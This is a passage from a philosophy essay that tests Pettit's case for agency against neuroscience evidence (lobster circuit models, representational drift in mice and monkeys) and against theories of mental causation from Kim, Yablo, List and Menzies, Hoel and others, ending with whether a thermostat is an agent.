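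About 20 percent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then took fifteen measurements, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, from recordings of 99 lobster preparations. They kept only the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every measurement. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of all those tested. These successful circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested. The seventh was almost always weak, exceeding the third of its six strengths in only 0.1 percent of the successful circuits.

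Prinz and colleagues also picked out three groups of circuits whose members matched even more closely, to within 10 percent on all fifteen measurements. Within each group, most synapses still varied over the full range. Later models gave broadly similar results. In one set of closely matched circuits described in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of fifteen parameters spanned more than 94 percent of their allowed range. But some parts of the circuit tolerate change better than others, as reported in another modelling paper, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*.

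The 2004 simulation measured no behaviour and compared different circuits. It therefore supports variation between systems, but Pettit needs variation within a single system. The researchers did propose that each animal's circuit has a target level of activity and adjusts some of its properties to compensate for changes in others. If so, a single lobster could pass from one setting to another over its life and keep its rhythm. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) investigated compensation experimentally in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show how real nervous systems are built.

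Two circuits can also produce similar output in one condition without having a similar pattern. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes "cryptic" differences between circuits, which stay hidden until something disturbs them. For example, injecting current can shift the timing of two seemingly identical circuits in different ways. Prinz and colleagues accepted that fewer of their circuits might meet their criteria if the circuits also had to work under the chemicals that modify the rhythm in a living animal. Since Pettit's pattern includes possible behaviour, two realisers that respond differently to ordinary disturbances don't realise the same pattern. In any case, the rhythm of a lobster's stomach isn't a purpose or a representation. The simulation makes internal invariance more credible, but isn't an example of it.

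### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

Evidence about a single animal over time comes from work on representational drift, the gradual change over days and weeks in how individual neurons respond to the same stimulus or task. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed neurons in five mice for about a month. (This Pettit is the neuroscientist Noah Pettit, not the philosopher.)

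The mice ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The walls at the start were white or black, and the next stretch looked the same in both cases. A mouse earned a reward for turning left after white walls or right after black ones. The mice had already learned the task and performed it almost perfectly throughout the weeks of recording. The study measured behaviour as well as neurons, which is essential for Pettit's purposes because a change of neurons shows internal invariance only if the behaviour stays the same.

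On any given day, about 29 percent of active neurons predicted the type of trial better than chance. These were largely different neurons on different days, and only about 2 percent of neurons predicted the trial type on every day the team could identify them. The team also built a statistical model of how each neuron's activity related to the mouse's running, its position, the cue and the reward. Over a twenty-day interval, only about 7 percent of neurons kept a consistent relationship to these features.

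These neurons matter to the task. When Driscoll and colleagues suppressed activity in the same region in a separate group of mice, performance fell from about 85 percent correct to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had learned the task. If the drifting cells had played no part in the task, their changes would have been irrelevant to what realises the mouse's representation of the cue. The experiment makes that less likely, although suppressing one region may also disturb neighbouring regions.

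Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found something similar in a region that neuroscientists had thought determines a smell's identity. They recorded the same neurons in mice for weeks. At any one time, the neurons' activity distinguished between odours. But when the team used the first day's recordings to train a classifier, a statistical procedure that sorts patterns of activity by odour, its accuracy fell close to chance by day 32. Daily exposure to an odour slowed this drift, which sped up again when the exposure stopped. The mice were only passively exposed to the odours, which can't show whether they still recognised them, so the study is strong evidence that the neurons' responses changed but much weaker evidence that the mice's behaviour stayed the same.

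Some apparent drift may come from slight changes in what the animal is doing. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* notes that Sadeh and Clopath (2022) emphasised this explanation for recordings from the visual system of mice. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* points to a related cause, which is that an animal may take in a familiar picture differently from one day to the next. If a mouse looks at a different part of the picture, its neurons receive different input, so a change in their activity needn't mean that a representation has a new realiser. When Driscoll and colleagues checked their own data for effects of behaviour, neuronal activity did differ between the trials on which the mice behaved most and least alike, but the difference was small compared with the change over time.

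If the cells that guide the mouse's legs depend on particular parietal neurons, the mouse should start turning the wrong way once those neurons change, yet its behaviour stays stable. In the 2017 study, a decoder trained on one day to estimate the trial type from neuronal activity was less accurate on later days, though it stayed above chance for more than a week. The readout would probably have to change along with the neurons to perform better.

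Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, suggest how a readout could stay reliable as neural codes drift. In recordings from parietal and visual cortex, they found that drift didn't fit a Gaussian random walk, in which change accumulates from many small steps. If a few cells change abruptly while the rest stay steady, a readout can use the steady cells to infer how the others have changed. Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026), in *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, analysed two published datasets from the same two areas and linked a cell's stability to how its activity is coupled with other neurons and with behaviour or stimuli. Both papers analyse how codes change, but neither offers a new demonstration that an animal's behaviour stays the same while they do.

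Of all this evidence, the maze experiment comes closest to showing replacement within one agent. The same mouse, facing the same walls, keeps turning the right way for the same reward while different neurons carry the information. The experiment also makes it harder to treat the monkeys' changing neurons as one recurring sequence, because the cells that made up the mice's sequence of activity along the maze changed over the weeks.

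### Whether the realisers differ in kind

Several philosophers doubt that variation of this sort amounts to multiple realisation. John Bickle, in *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003), argued that molecular neuroscientists often find one mechanism where philosophers expected many. His main case is the consolidation of short-term into long-term memory, which depends on the same molecular pathway in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. If such different animals use the same molecules, differences between two neurons in one mouse look minor.

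Bickle's example counts most directly against Putnam, because it compares species. To extend it to Pettit, one would have to argue that the realiser stays the same because the same molecular mechanism stores the mouse's memory of the maze, whichever neurons are involved. The mechanism may well be the same. But the mouse would also use it if it had learned to turn right instead of left after white walls, so the mechanism alone can't explain why the mouse turns left. We also need to know which cells have changed and how they connect to the rest of the brain, and drift seems to alter both.

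Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set out a more general objection in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They argue that two things are multiple realisations of one kind only if they do the same job in relevantly different ways. Shapiro's favourite example is the corkscrew. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour aren't different realisations, because colour plays no part in removing a cork, but two that pull the cork by different mechanisms may be. The difference must also go beyond the variation we expect among members of a kind.

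Most of the lobster circuits do badly by this standard because they have the same three cell types and the same layout, and differ mainly in the strength of their connections, like corkscrews with longer and shorter levers. Circuits in which a synapse has zero strength are better candidates, since they lack a connection that others have. The mouse neurons may do even worse than most of the lobster circuits. They lie in the same layers of the same region, and a biologist might have no reason to classify Monday's neurons differently from next month's.

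Pettit can grant all this and still keep much of his argument. His sceptic proposes to explain the mouse's turn by its neurons. If she cites the particular neurons that fired today, she cites something the turn didn't need, because in a month the mouse will make the same turn without most of them. This holds even though the old and new neurons are of the same biological type. If a choir replaces one soprano with another, naming the first soprano no longer explains the sound.

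The sceptic would do better to cite something the old and new neurons have in common. "Layer 2/3 cells are active in parietal cortex" is too broad, because it is also true when the mouse turns right. She needs a neuronal description that stays true through the drift but still distinguishes white from black.

### Stability at the scale of populations

A description of a whole population of neurons might meet both demands. Driscoll and colleagues found that many statistical properties of the population stayed similar from day to day, including its overall activity and how well it distinguished the two types of trial. These statistics won't give the sceptic what she needs, because a population can be equally active on white and black trials. But the relations between patterns of activity may also stay stable, and they are more informative.

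Suppose four neurons encode whether the walls are white or black. At first, white walls make the first neuron fire ten times and black walls make the second fire ten times, which we can write as (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 0). A month later, white produces (0, 0, 10, 0) and black produces (0, 0, 0, 10). Every neuron's role has changed, but the distance between the two patterns is the square root of 200, or about 14, in both months. A transformation that leaves all such distances unchanged, like turning a map without stretching it, is called orthogonal. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that earlier studies found drift within single regions to be consistent with such transformations, and examines whether different regions drift together. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* cites a theory by Qin and colleagues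 that explains how such rotations could arise from noisy learning in a network with many equally good solutions.

The distances between patterns don't determine on their own what each pattern represents. If the responses to white and black changed places, the distance between them would stay the same. But the mouse would turn the wrong way unless the rest of its brain also adjusted. So the sceptic must also describe how each pattern relates to the walls and to the turns. Her description then starts to resemble the role that functionalists use to define a representation.

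The strongest evidence for a stable population description comes from *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego et al., 2020). The researchers recorded neurons in the motor, premotor and somatosensory cortex of monkeys that performed a reaching task for up to two years. The activity of a hundred neurons at one moment can be described as a point in a hundred-dimensional space. Because many neurons rise and fall together, the point tends to stay near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and during a reach it traces a path along that surface. The individual neurons recorded changed over the two years, but the paths remained much the same once the researchers had aligned them mathematically. Decoders that used the aligned paths continued to predict the monkeys' movements, while fixed decoders that used the recorded neurons directly became much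 worse.

This study measured behaviour, but it did not isolate drift. Electrodes pick up different cells over time, so some of the turnover was in which neurons the researchers could record, not in which neurons controlled the movement. Either way, the sceptic can now explain a reach by citing a path of population activity that persists whichever neurons we sample. At that scale, the realiser may not vary at all, in which case Pettit's premise that realisers vary would be false.

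Pettit can partly reply by pointing to how the researchers aligned the paths. They compared activity from reaches towards corresponding targets, so they used what the monkeys were doing to find the common pattern. The pattern can still be real, since scientists often use behaviour to find out which brain states matter. But the study doesn't show how to identify the pattern from neurons alone.

The sceptic faces a larger difficulty, because a reach is much narrower than a purpose. A monkey that wants juice can reach for it with either hand, press a lever or lean forward and drink. Gallego and colleagues showed that similar activity accompanies similar practised reaches, but they didn't show that a single path of activity accompanies everything an animal might do for the same purpose. Someone may yet find a population state that covers all of those actions.

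Pettit's argument therefore works better against explanations that list individual neurons than against explanations in terms of population activity. The maze experiment is good evidence that the individual neurons acting as realisers can change while the animal goes on doing the same thing. To show that population activity can change in the same way, he needs support from experiments that follow one purpose through many kinds of action. If a stable population state turned out to accompany the woman's desire for coffee in all its forms, she would be just as much an agent, because she would still pursue coffee based on where she believed the cup was. But Pettit could no longer use internal invariance to show that explaining her behaviour by that desire captures something every neuronal explanation misses.

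## What an explanation by purposes and beliefs adds to a neuronal one

Pettit's case for citing purposes as well as their realisers rests on program explanation, which he and Frank Jackson developed in several papers, including *Program Explanation* (1990), long before he wrote about group agents. They introduced it with an example unrelated to minds.

### The flask that cracks

Someone seals a flask of water and heats it until the water boils and the flask cracks. We could explain the crack by saying that the water was boiling. We could also explain it by describing one molecule, which struck the glass at a certain spot with enough momentum to break a bond there. (In a real flask countless collisions share the work, but replacing "one molecule" with "this set of collisions" changes nothing in the argument.)

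If the molecule produced the crack, it isn't obvious what the boiling contributed. Jackson and Pettit rule out two ordinary ways in which one factor can work with another. The boiling didn't come first and set the molecule moving, because the boiling at that moment consisted of molecules moving in that way. It also didn't push on the glass alongside the molecule, because only molecules touched the glass.

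The boiling made the crack almost inevitable. At that temperature so many molecules move so fast that one or another was nearly certain to hit the glass hard enough to crack it. If the molecule that did so had been a millimetre further away, another would have broken the flask a moment later. Jackson and Pettit compare this to a computer program, which ensures that a machine will print the right total, although electronic events alone cause the printing. In their terms, the boiling "programs for" the crack. A program explanation cites a higher-level state whose presence ensures that some realiser or other will produce the effect.

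A state programs for an effect only if its realisers include whatever produces that effect, so "ensures" must mean more than "is a reliable sign of". Boiling consists of the motion of the water's molecules, so you can't stop the boiling and leave the fast molecules as they were. A falling barometer indicates that something will probably produce a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm, because its reading isn't realised in the movements of the air. If you hold the needle still, the storm arrives anyway.

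Jackson and Pettit conclude that someone who knows only about the molecule lacks something, even though she knows exactly what produced the crack. If she also knew about the boiling, she would know that the flask would have cracked without that molecule, and that she should turn down the heat next time.

### From evidence to belief to action

The woman's reach for her cup contains two steps of this kind. First, she is looking at the cup, which stands to her left in good light, and this evidence ensures that she will enter some neuronal state that realises the representation "cup on the left". Which state she enters may depend on the angle of her head, how tired she is, or which of her cells have changed since last month. Second, that representation and her desire for coffee ensure that some neuronal state will send her hand to the left.

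Pettit's two kinds of reliability correspond to these two steps. If the woman has evidential reliability, the evidence programs for her representations, and if she has executive reliability, her purposes and representations program for her actions. Neither step has to be certain, because a program explanation can rest on a high probability. The woman sometimes overlooks a cup in plain sight, so the evidence makes it only very probable that she will represent it. In the flask, too, there was a tiny chance that no molecule would strike hard enough.

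Pettit notes that programming is relative to a level. Relative to the woman's belief, the firing of a neuron produces the reach. But the firing involves ions crossing a membrane, and slightly different ions would have done just as well. Relative to the movements of those ions, the firing only ensures that some movements or other will pass the signal on. The ions in turn have parts. The account doesn't need a bottom level where programming stops and production begins, because it only compares a state with its realisers at some lower level.

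### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that anyone who distinguishes a desire from its neuronal realiser leaves the desire with no causal work to do. His argument runs as follows for the woman's reach:

1. Her desire for coffee supervenes on her neuronal state but is distinct from it.
2. Her neuronal state is enough to cause the reach.
3. An event doesn't have two distinct sufficient causes at the same time unless it is overdetermined, as when two assassins' bullets hit a man's heart at the same instant.
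4. Actions aren't overdetermined in this way. If they were, a coincidence like that of the two bullets would occur every time anyone did anything.
5. So her desire didn't cause the reach.

One way to keep the desire as a cause is to deny that it is distinct from the neuronal state, which is the option Kim preferred. On his view, each occurrence of the desire has exactly the causal powers of its realiser on that occasion. But if Monday's desire has one realiser and Tuesday's has another, "wanting coffee" groups together states that may have little in common as causes, a result that would disappoint someone who explains behaviour by purposes.

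Jackson and Pettit concede to Kim that the desire doesn't produce the reach in the way its realiser does. They claim only that the desire is causally relevant because it ensures that some such realiser is present. This may disappoint readers who want their desires to move their arms directly. But the sceptic who thinks purposes are dispensable is making a claim about what an explanation must mention, and a state can be indispensable to an explanation without producing the effect in that way, as in the boiling water example.

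Kim's earlier model, supervenient causation, can look very similar to program explanation. On that model, a mental state causes behaviour if it supervenes on a physical state that causes the behaviour. Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, argues that philosophers on both sides have been wrong to treat the two models as alike, because they rest on different supervenience theses. The flask example also separates them. Suppose the glass was so strong that only a freak collision could have cracked it, and one occurred. The boiling supervened on molecular motions that included this collision, and those motions cracked the flask, so Kim's model would still count the boiling as a cause. But the boiling came nowhere near ensuring a crack, so there is no program explanation.

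Kim's argument also seems to apply below the level of neurons. If a neuron's firing supervenes on the movements of ions, and these are enough to cause the reach, the firing seems to add nothing as a cause. The same reasoning then applies to the ions and their parts. Ned Block argued in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003) that, by this reasoning, nothing would cause anything if physics has no bottom level. Kim replied that identities between levels can prevent this, since a state described in two ways is still a single cause. A world without a bottom level is less of a problem for Jackson and Pettit, provided that they treat "produces" as relative to a level, like "programs for". If they reserved real production for the lowest level, they would face Block's problem too.

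### Block's worry about states defined by their effects

Block raised a different difficulty in *Can the Mind Change the World?* (1990). If the functionalist definition of wanting coffee mentions reaching for coffee, then "she reached for the coffee because she wanted it" begins to resemble the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. A pill has dormitive virtue if it has some property or other that causes sleep. A chemical property causes the sleep, and the pill's dormitive virtue is just the fact that it has such a property. Block allowed that dormitive virtue can have effects when somebody recognises it, as when a patient who knows he has taken a sleeping pill dozes off from suggestion alone. But most brain states don't produce their effects by being recognised.

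This complaint applies less to the belief that the cup is on the left than to a sleeping pill, because no single effect defines the belief. With this belief, the woman reaches left if she wants coffee, moves her hand to the right if she wants to keep her sleeve out of the coffee, and answers "by the toaster" if her husband asks where the cup is. Citing the belief to explain why she reached left therefore rules out some alternatives, such as that she thought the cup was on her right and was reaching for the milk.

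Block could strengthen his point by combining the states, since the reach follows almost by definition from the belief, the desire for coffee, the absence of stronger desires and a body in working order. Jackson and Pettit can accept this, because a state that programs for an effect is supposed to come close to guaranteeing it. But it's still an empirical discovery that the woman has states that fill these roles, since a tumbleweed could reach the same cup without any. Even citing the dormitive virtue is slightly informative if the patient might instead have fallen asleep because the lecture bored him.

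Block's worry does show that programming is too common to be a mark of agency on its own. A sleeping pill's dormitive virtue programs for sleep and a wine glass's fragility programs for breaking, so both support program explanations. Pettit needs the rest of the purposive-representational pattern to explain why the woman is an agent and the glass is not.

### Proportionality

Stephen Yablo defended the causal role of mental states in a different way. In *Mental Causation* (1992) he imagines a pigeon named Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She is shown a scarlet triangle and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because it was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at crimson as well.

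Yablo generalises this using determinables and their determinates, which are more specific ways of having the determinable property. Scarlet, for example, is a determinate of red. A cause is proportional to its effect if it is both *required* and *enough*. It is required if the effect wouldn't have occurred had any less specific version of the cause occurred without it. It is enough if no more specific version of it was required. Scarlet isn't required, because red without scarlet would also have made Sophie peck. "Coloured" isn't enough, because a more specific colour was required. Red is both required and enough, so it is proportional to Sophie's pecking.

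Yablo argues that mental states relate to their neuronal realisers as red relates to scarlet. If so, Kim's third premise doesn't apply to them, since nobody thinks that the triangle's being red and its being scarlet compete as causes the way two bullets do. And if the woman would have reached for the cup even with slightly different neurons at work, her belief is proportional to the reach, while the exact neuronal state is too specific to be. Philosophers dispute the analogy because scarlet and crimson differ in colour, the same respect in which both are red, whereas two neuronal realisers of a belief don't differ in what the woman believes.

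Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober deny in *Against Proportionality* (2012) that a cause has to be proportional. They draw on interventionism, a theory of causation that James Woodward developed. As Franklin-Hall summarises it in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (2016), two features are causally related if, in some background circumstances, an ideal manipulation of one would change the other. Sophie stops pecking if we repaint her scarlet triangle blue, so its being scarlet caused her to peck, even though crimson would have had the same effect.

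If proportionality is a condition on being a cause, this objection is good, and it would stop Pettit from using the principle to deny that neurons cause reaches. But he doesn't need to deny this, and could instead use proportionality as a guide to which of several genuine causes an explanation should cite. Interventionism allows for such a guide because, as Franklin-Hall points out, high-level features can meet its condition for causation just as well as fine-grained physical ones. Woodward appeals to something like proportionality to explain why the high-level cause is sometimes the better one to cite.

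Franklin-Hall argues that this modest use fails too, because interventionism doesn't sufficiently restrict the variables we may use in an explanation. It therefore either gives no preference to high-level explanations or favours explanations so general that they are almost vacuous. Suppose, for example, that we explain Sophie's pecking with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and blue. Every change in that variable changes whether she pecks, so the explanation doesn't seem too specific, and "red" loses its advantage. Or suppose that Sophie also pecks when somebody tickles her. "The triangle was red or somebody tickled her" then covers more of the cases in which she pecks than "the triangle was red" does. By the same reasoning, "something happened that was enough to make her peck" would be an even better explanation.

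The same problem arises for the woman's reach. A cramp might also jerk her hand to the left. "She believed the cup was on the left or she had a cramp" then covers more leftward movements than the belief alone, but nobody would call it a better explanation. A single effect can't determine the right level of description. The woman's other possible desires help because the belief and the cramp would then have different effects. If she wanted to avoid the cup, the belief would send her hand to the right, while the cramp would still jerk it to the left. Pettit's pattern covers many such cases, so it constrains the choice of variables in a way that Sophie's single habit doesn't. This gives him a reason to group the woman's neuronal states one way rather than another, though it doesn't solve Franklin-Hall's problem for explanation in general.

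### Difference-making

Christian List, who later wrote with Pettit on group agency, and Peter Menzies gave the idea a more exact form in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). They hold that a state F causes an effect G if F makes a difference to G, which requires two counterfactuals to be true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

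To evaluate such a conditional, we look at the possible situations where its "if" clause holds and that are most similar to the actual one. On David Lewis's standard rule, no other situation is as similar to the actual one as it is to itself, so the first conditional is automatically true whenever F and G both occur. List and Menzies relax the rule so that slightly different situations count as equally close. The first conditional is then true only if G also occurs in all of those situations where F does.

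Suppose the woman wants coffee and her brain can be in any of eight states, N1 to N8. States N1 to N4 each realise "cup on the left" and send her hand left, while N5 to N8 each realise "cup on the right" and send her hand right. This time the cup is on the left, she is in N2, and she reaches left. Suppose also that small fluctuations in her brain might easily have put her in N1, N3 or N4 instead, but that putting her in N5 would have required a bigger change, such as moving the cup.

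Her belief that the cup is on the left meets both of List and Menzies's conditions. In all the closest situations where she has this belief, she reaches left, and in the closest situations where she lacks it, she believes the cup is on the right and reaches right. N2 meets the first condition but not the second, because if she hadn't been in N2, she would have been in N1, N3 or N4 and would still have reached left.

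List and Menzies call this kind of causal relation realisation-insensitive. The belief makes a difference to the reach, and the reach would still have occurred in at least some of the closest situations where a different neuronal state realises the belief. They prove that, whenever this condition holds, the actual realiser does not make a difference to the behaviour. The mental state then excludes the neuronal one as a cause of the behaviour, which is the reverse of what Kim expected.

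Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, distinguishes two principles that help locate the disagreement with Kim. The first is that if a neuronal property is causally sufficient for some behaviour, no distinct mental property that supervenes on it causes that behaviour. If causes are difference-makers, the eight states are a counterexample to this principle, because N2 is sufficient for the leftward reach but the belief causes the reach. The second is that a mental property and the distinct neuronal property on which it supervenes never both cause the same behaviour. The eight states are consistent with this principle, because only the belief makes a difference.

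A small change to the example does violate it. Suppose N1, N3 and N4 would have left the woman's hand in her lap, but her brain was so securely in N2 that none of them could easily have occurred. In the closest situations where she has the belief, her brain is still in N2 and she reaches left. If her brain hadn't been in N2, she wouldn't have reached left. The belief and N2 now both make a difference. List and Menzies conclude that exclusion principles are true in some cases and false in others, and that philosophers therefore can't settle the question of mental causation by general argument alone.

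A physiologist may object that N2 did cause the reach, since she could follow the signal from N2 down the spinal cord to the arm. Both results are easier to accept if we separate producing an effect from making a difference to it. N2 produced the reach, as the molecule produced the crack, but the reach depended on the belief. Jackson and Pettit had already drawn a similar distinction between producing and programming.

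The result also depends on which situations count as closest. If the only way to take the woman out of N2 had been to move the cup to the right, the closest alternatives would have been N5 to N8, and N2 would have made a difference. The sceptic can fairly ask why small fluctuations should count as closer than movements of a cup. Driscoll and colleagues' experiment eases this worry somewhat, because different neurons were active when the same mice faced the same walls weeks apart, so in that case the alternative realisers actually occurred.

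### How many bits the belief carries

Since Pettit's claim is about information, it's natural to use Claude Shannon's measure of it. Suppose the woman is equally likely to be in any of the eight states. An observer who doesn't know her state has no idea whether she will reach left or right, so he has 1 bit of uncertainty about the reach. If he learns that she is in N2, he can predict the reach and so gains 1 bit of information about it. If he learns only that she believes the cup is on the left, he also gains 1 bit, because he can predict the reach just as well.

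It takes 3 bits to identify one of eight neuronal states and 1 bit to identify one of two beliefs. The 2 extra bits in the neuronal description don't help predict the reach, so describing the belief instead is a real saving, much like Dennett's describing a frame of dots by its bars. But the sceptic has always granted that talk of beliefs is convenient.

No other choice of numbers would make the belief more informative than the neuronal state. Write N for the neuronal state, M for the belief and A for the action, and let I(X;A) be the number of bits that X carries about A. Because N settles M, anyone who knows N also knows M, and the chain rule for information gives

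I(N;A) = I(M;A) + I(N;A | M)

where the last term is what N still adds about the action once we know the belief. That term can't be negative, so I(M;A) can never exceed I(N;A). This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing data can preserve or lose information about something but can't create it. In the eight-state example the last term is zero. If N1 to N4 had sent her hand left at slightly different speeds, and speed counted as part of the action, the last term would be positive and the neuronal description would carry more.

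In Shannon's sense, beliefs add no information to the neuronal states on which they supervene. If the belief adds information, it must be about what the woman would have done if another neuronal state had realised the belief. Shannon's measure depends on the probabilities of the states, and doesn't measure what we learn about N3 when someone explains her reach by N2.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has nevertheless argued that a coarse description can carry more causal information than a fine one. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, measure this with "effective information". If you set a system to one of its possible states, choosing each with equal probability, the effective information is the number of bits that state carries about the next one. Hoel calls it causal emergence when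 the coarse description has more effective information than the fine one.

A system with four states is enough to produce it. From any of the first three states, the system moves to one of those three with equal probability. Once in the fourth, it stays there. If we set the system to each state equally often, each is equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing which state we set removes only part of this uncertainty. Three times out of four we set one of the first three, which leaves three equally likely outcomes, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. One time in four we set the fourth, which leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is three quarters of 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 minus 1.19, or about 0.81 bits.

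We can now treat the first three states as a single state, A, and call the fourth B. Each of these two states is always followed by itself. If we set A and B equally often, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing which one we set removes all of it. The coarse description therefore scores 1 bit, compared with 0.81 for the fine one.

The two scores come from different experiments, so they don't contradict the data-processing inequality. Setting all four states equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, while setting A and B equally often puts it in A only half of the time. If we keep the first experiment and stop distinguishing among the first three states, the coarse description scores 0.81 bits, the same as the fine one. If we keep the second experiment, the fine description also scores 1 bit. In this case the gain comes entirely from setting the fourth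 state more often.

In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), Hoel compared a coarse description of a system to a code that an engineer uses to send messages over a noisy line. A well-chosen code uses some inputs more often than others, which gets more information through the line than using every input equally. On this view, the coarse description reveals a capacity the system already had.

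Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the equal probabilities come from the theorist, not from the system under study. They also argue that an intervention on a coarse state is ambiguous, because one can set the system to A by putting it in any of three fine states, which may have different effects. Joe Dewhurst (2021), in *Causal emergence from effective information*, thinks the measure supports at most an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns what is informative to us.

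To address the suspicion that the result was a quirk of one measure, Renzo Comolatti and Hoel examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022). They found cases of causal emergence with all of them. Hoel then revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). The first version identified the one scale at which a system's causal information is greatest. The newer version builds on measures of how sufficient and necessary causes are for their effects, and calculates what each scale contributes beyond the scales below it, so several scales can contribute at once.

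The original measure does little to support Pettit's argument. In the eight-state example, four states realise each belief, so setting the states equally often also sets the beliefs equally often, and both descriptions score 1 bit. Suppose instead that six states realised "cup on the left" and two realised "cup on the right". Setting the eight states equally often would then give about 0.81 bits about the reach, while setting the two beliefs equally often would still give 1 bit. The belief would seem to have an advantage over the neurons, although the woman would reach for her cup just as before. The score changes because the number of states realising each belief has changed, whereas Pettit's argument requires only that there is more than one.

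### A weak claim and a strong one

The physiologist explains the woman's reach by saying that she was in N2 and that N2 sends her hand left. This leaves out what N1, N3 and N4 would have done. In the eight-state example, it's true that explanations citing only the actual realiser omit this information, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that no neuronal theory, however complete, could contain it.

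The strong claim is false in this example. A physiologist could list all eight states and the reach each one produces without using the word "belief" or mentioning a cup. Anyone who read the list could see that N1, N3 and N4 would also have sent the woman's hand to the left.

A longer list would also show what N1 to N4 have in common. The physiologist could add what each state does when the woman wants to avoid the cup, when her husband asks where it is, and so on. She could then group the states by what they do in these conditions. N1 to N4 would form one group, which would exclude the neuronal state behind a cramp. The physiologist could also record that states in this group form when light from a cup on the left reaches the retinas. She would then have found the role that functionalists use to define the belief, and would lack only a name for it.

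Pettit can still point to an advantage for anyone whose list of neuronal states is incomplete. Suppose that over the next month the woman's brain changes and a ninth, unrecorded state takes over from N2. The physiologist's list of eight contains no prediction for it. An observer who knows that the woman wants coffee and that she can see the cup on her left will predict that she reaches left, whatever state her brain is in. Nobody has listed all the states a human brain could be in, so this advantage applies to every actual observer. But a complete neuronal theory would cover the ninth state too, so the advantage is only over the neuronal theories we have.

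Pettit's wording in 2014 supports the weak reading. He claims that a constant realiser would leave no reason to cite the attitude in its place. Here he is comparing the attitude with a particular lower-level state as explanations of an action, not with a theory that covers every state the system could be in. He also accepts that a system's purposes and representations supervene on lower-level facts, which counts against the strong reading. Jackson went further in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) and argued that a complete enough physical description of the world would entail the psychological facts a priori.

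The weak claim doesn't answer the strong charge that Pettit wants to answer, that agents are theoretical fictions, because a sceptic with a complete neuronal theory in mind can accept it without giving up anything. She can agree that "she was in N2" is a poor explanation and offer the sorted list instead. Pettit's best answer is that the sorted list still includes the woman's beliefs. It contains the same groups of states, formed by the same evidence and leading to the same actions, and someone who uses it to predict her next reach relies on the pattern that he calls agency. The sceptic can do without the words "belief" and "purpose", but that doesn't show that they refer to a fiction, just as a complete account of the molecules wouldn't show that the water wasn't boiling.

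## Why a thermostat is, or is not, an agent

Pettit argues that if a purpose always had the same realiser, there would be no reason to cite the purpose rather than the realiser. A household thermostat looks like a real example. It seems to aim at a comfortable room, and one small piece of metal does all of its sensing.

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a bimetal strip, two thin layers of different metals, such as brass and steel, bonded together. Brass expands more than steel as it warms and shrinks more as it cools, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. Suppose the owner sets the thermostat to 20 degrees. When the room cools to 19, the strip touches an electrical contact and turns on a heater. As the room warms, the strip moves away and the heater stops. At 21 degrees, the strip touches a contact on its other side, which turns on a cooler.

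A thermostat seems to fit the definition of an agent. It has one purpose, keeping the room near 20 degrees, and one kind of representation, the position of its bimetallic strip, which stands for the room's temperature. The representation changes with the evidence, and turning on the heater tends to warm a cold room. We can even make sense of its mistakes. If someone mounts the thermostat in a cold draught, the heater will run until the rest of the room is stifling, as we would expect of a system that represented the whole room as cold.

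### Pettit's two diagnoses

Pettit denies that a simple heating-cooling system is an agent, but he has explained why in two different ways. In 2009 he granted that the system has a high degree of external invariance but excluded it on internal grounds, because one simple mechanism always realises the pattern. Saying that the system represents the room as too cold is then just a grander way of saying that the strip has touched the contact. In his 2014 paper on fictions, he held that the system fails on both internal and external grounds.

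The two diagnoses differ on what it would take to turn the thermostat into an agent. If the 2009 diagnosis is right, an engineer could do it by making the thermostat's insides more varied, even if its behavior stayed exactly the same in all circumstances. If the 2014 diagnosis is right, the thermostat would also have to cope with a wider range of circumstances.

How much external invariance the thermostat has depends on how we count circumstances. A room can lose heat because a window is open, the night is frosty or twenty guests have left, and the system corrects for all of these. If we count the causes of a temperature change, the range is enormous. But each cause affects the system only by changing the temperature of the strip, and the system can respond only by heating or cooling.

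If the heater breaks, a person who was cold might fetch a blanket, light a fire or go next door, but the thermostat just keeps its contact closed. Or suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that the cooler comes on when the room is cold. The room gets colder, which keeps the contact closed and the cooler running. A person who found that a heating knob made her colder would soon turn it the other way.

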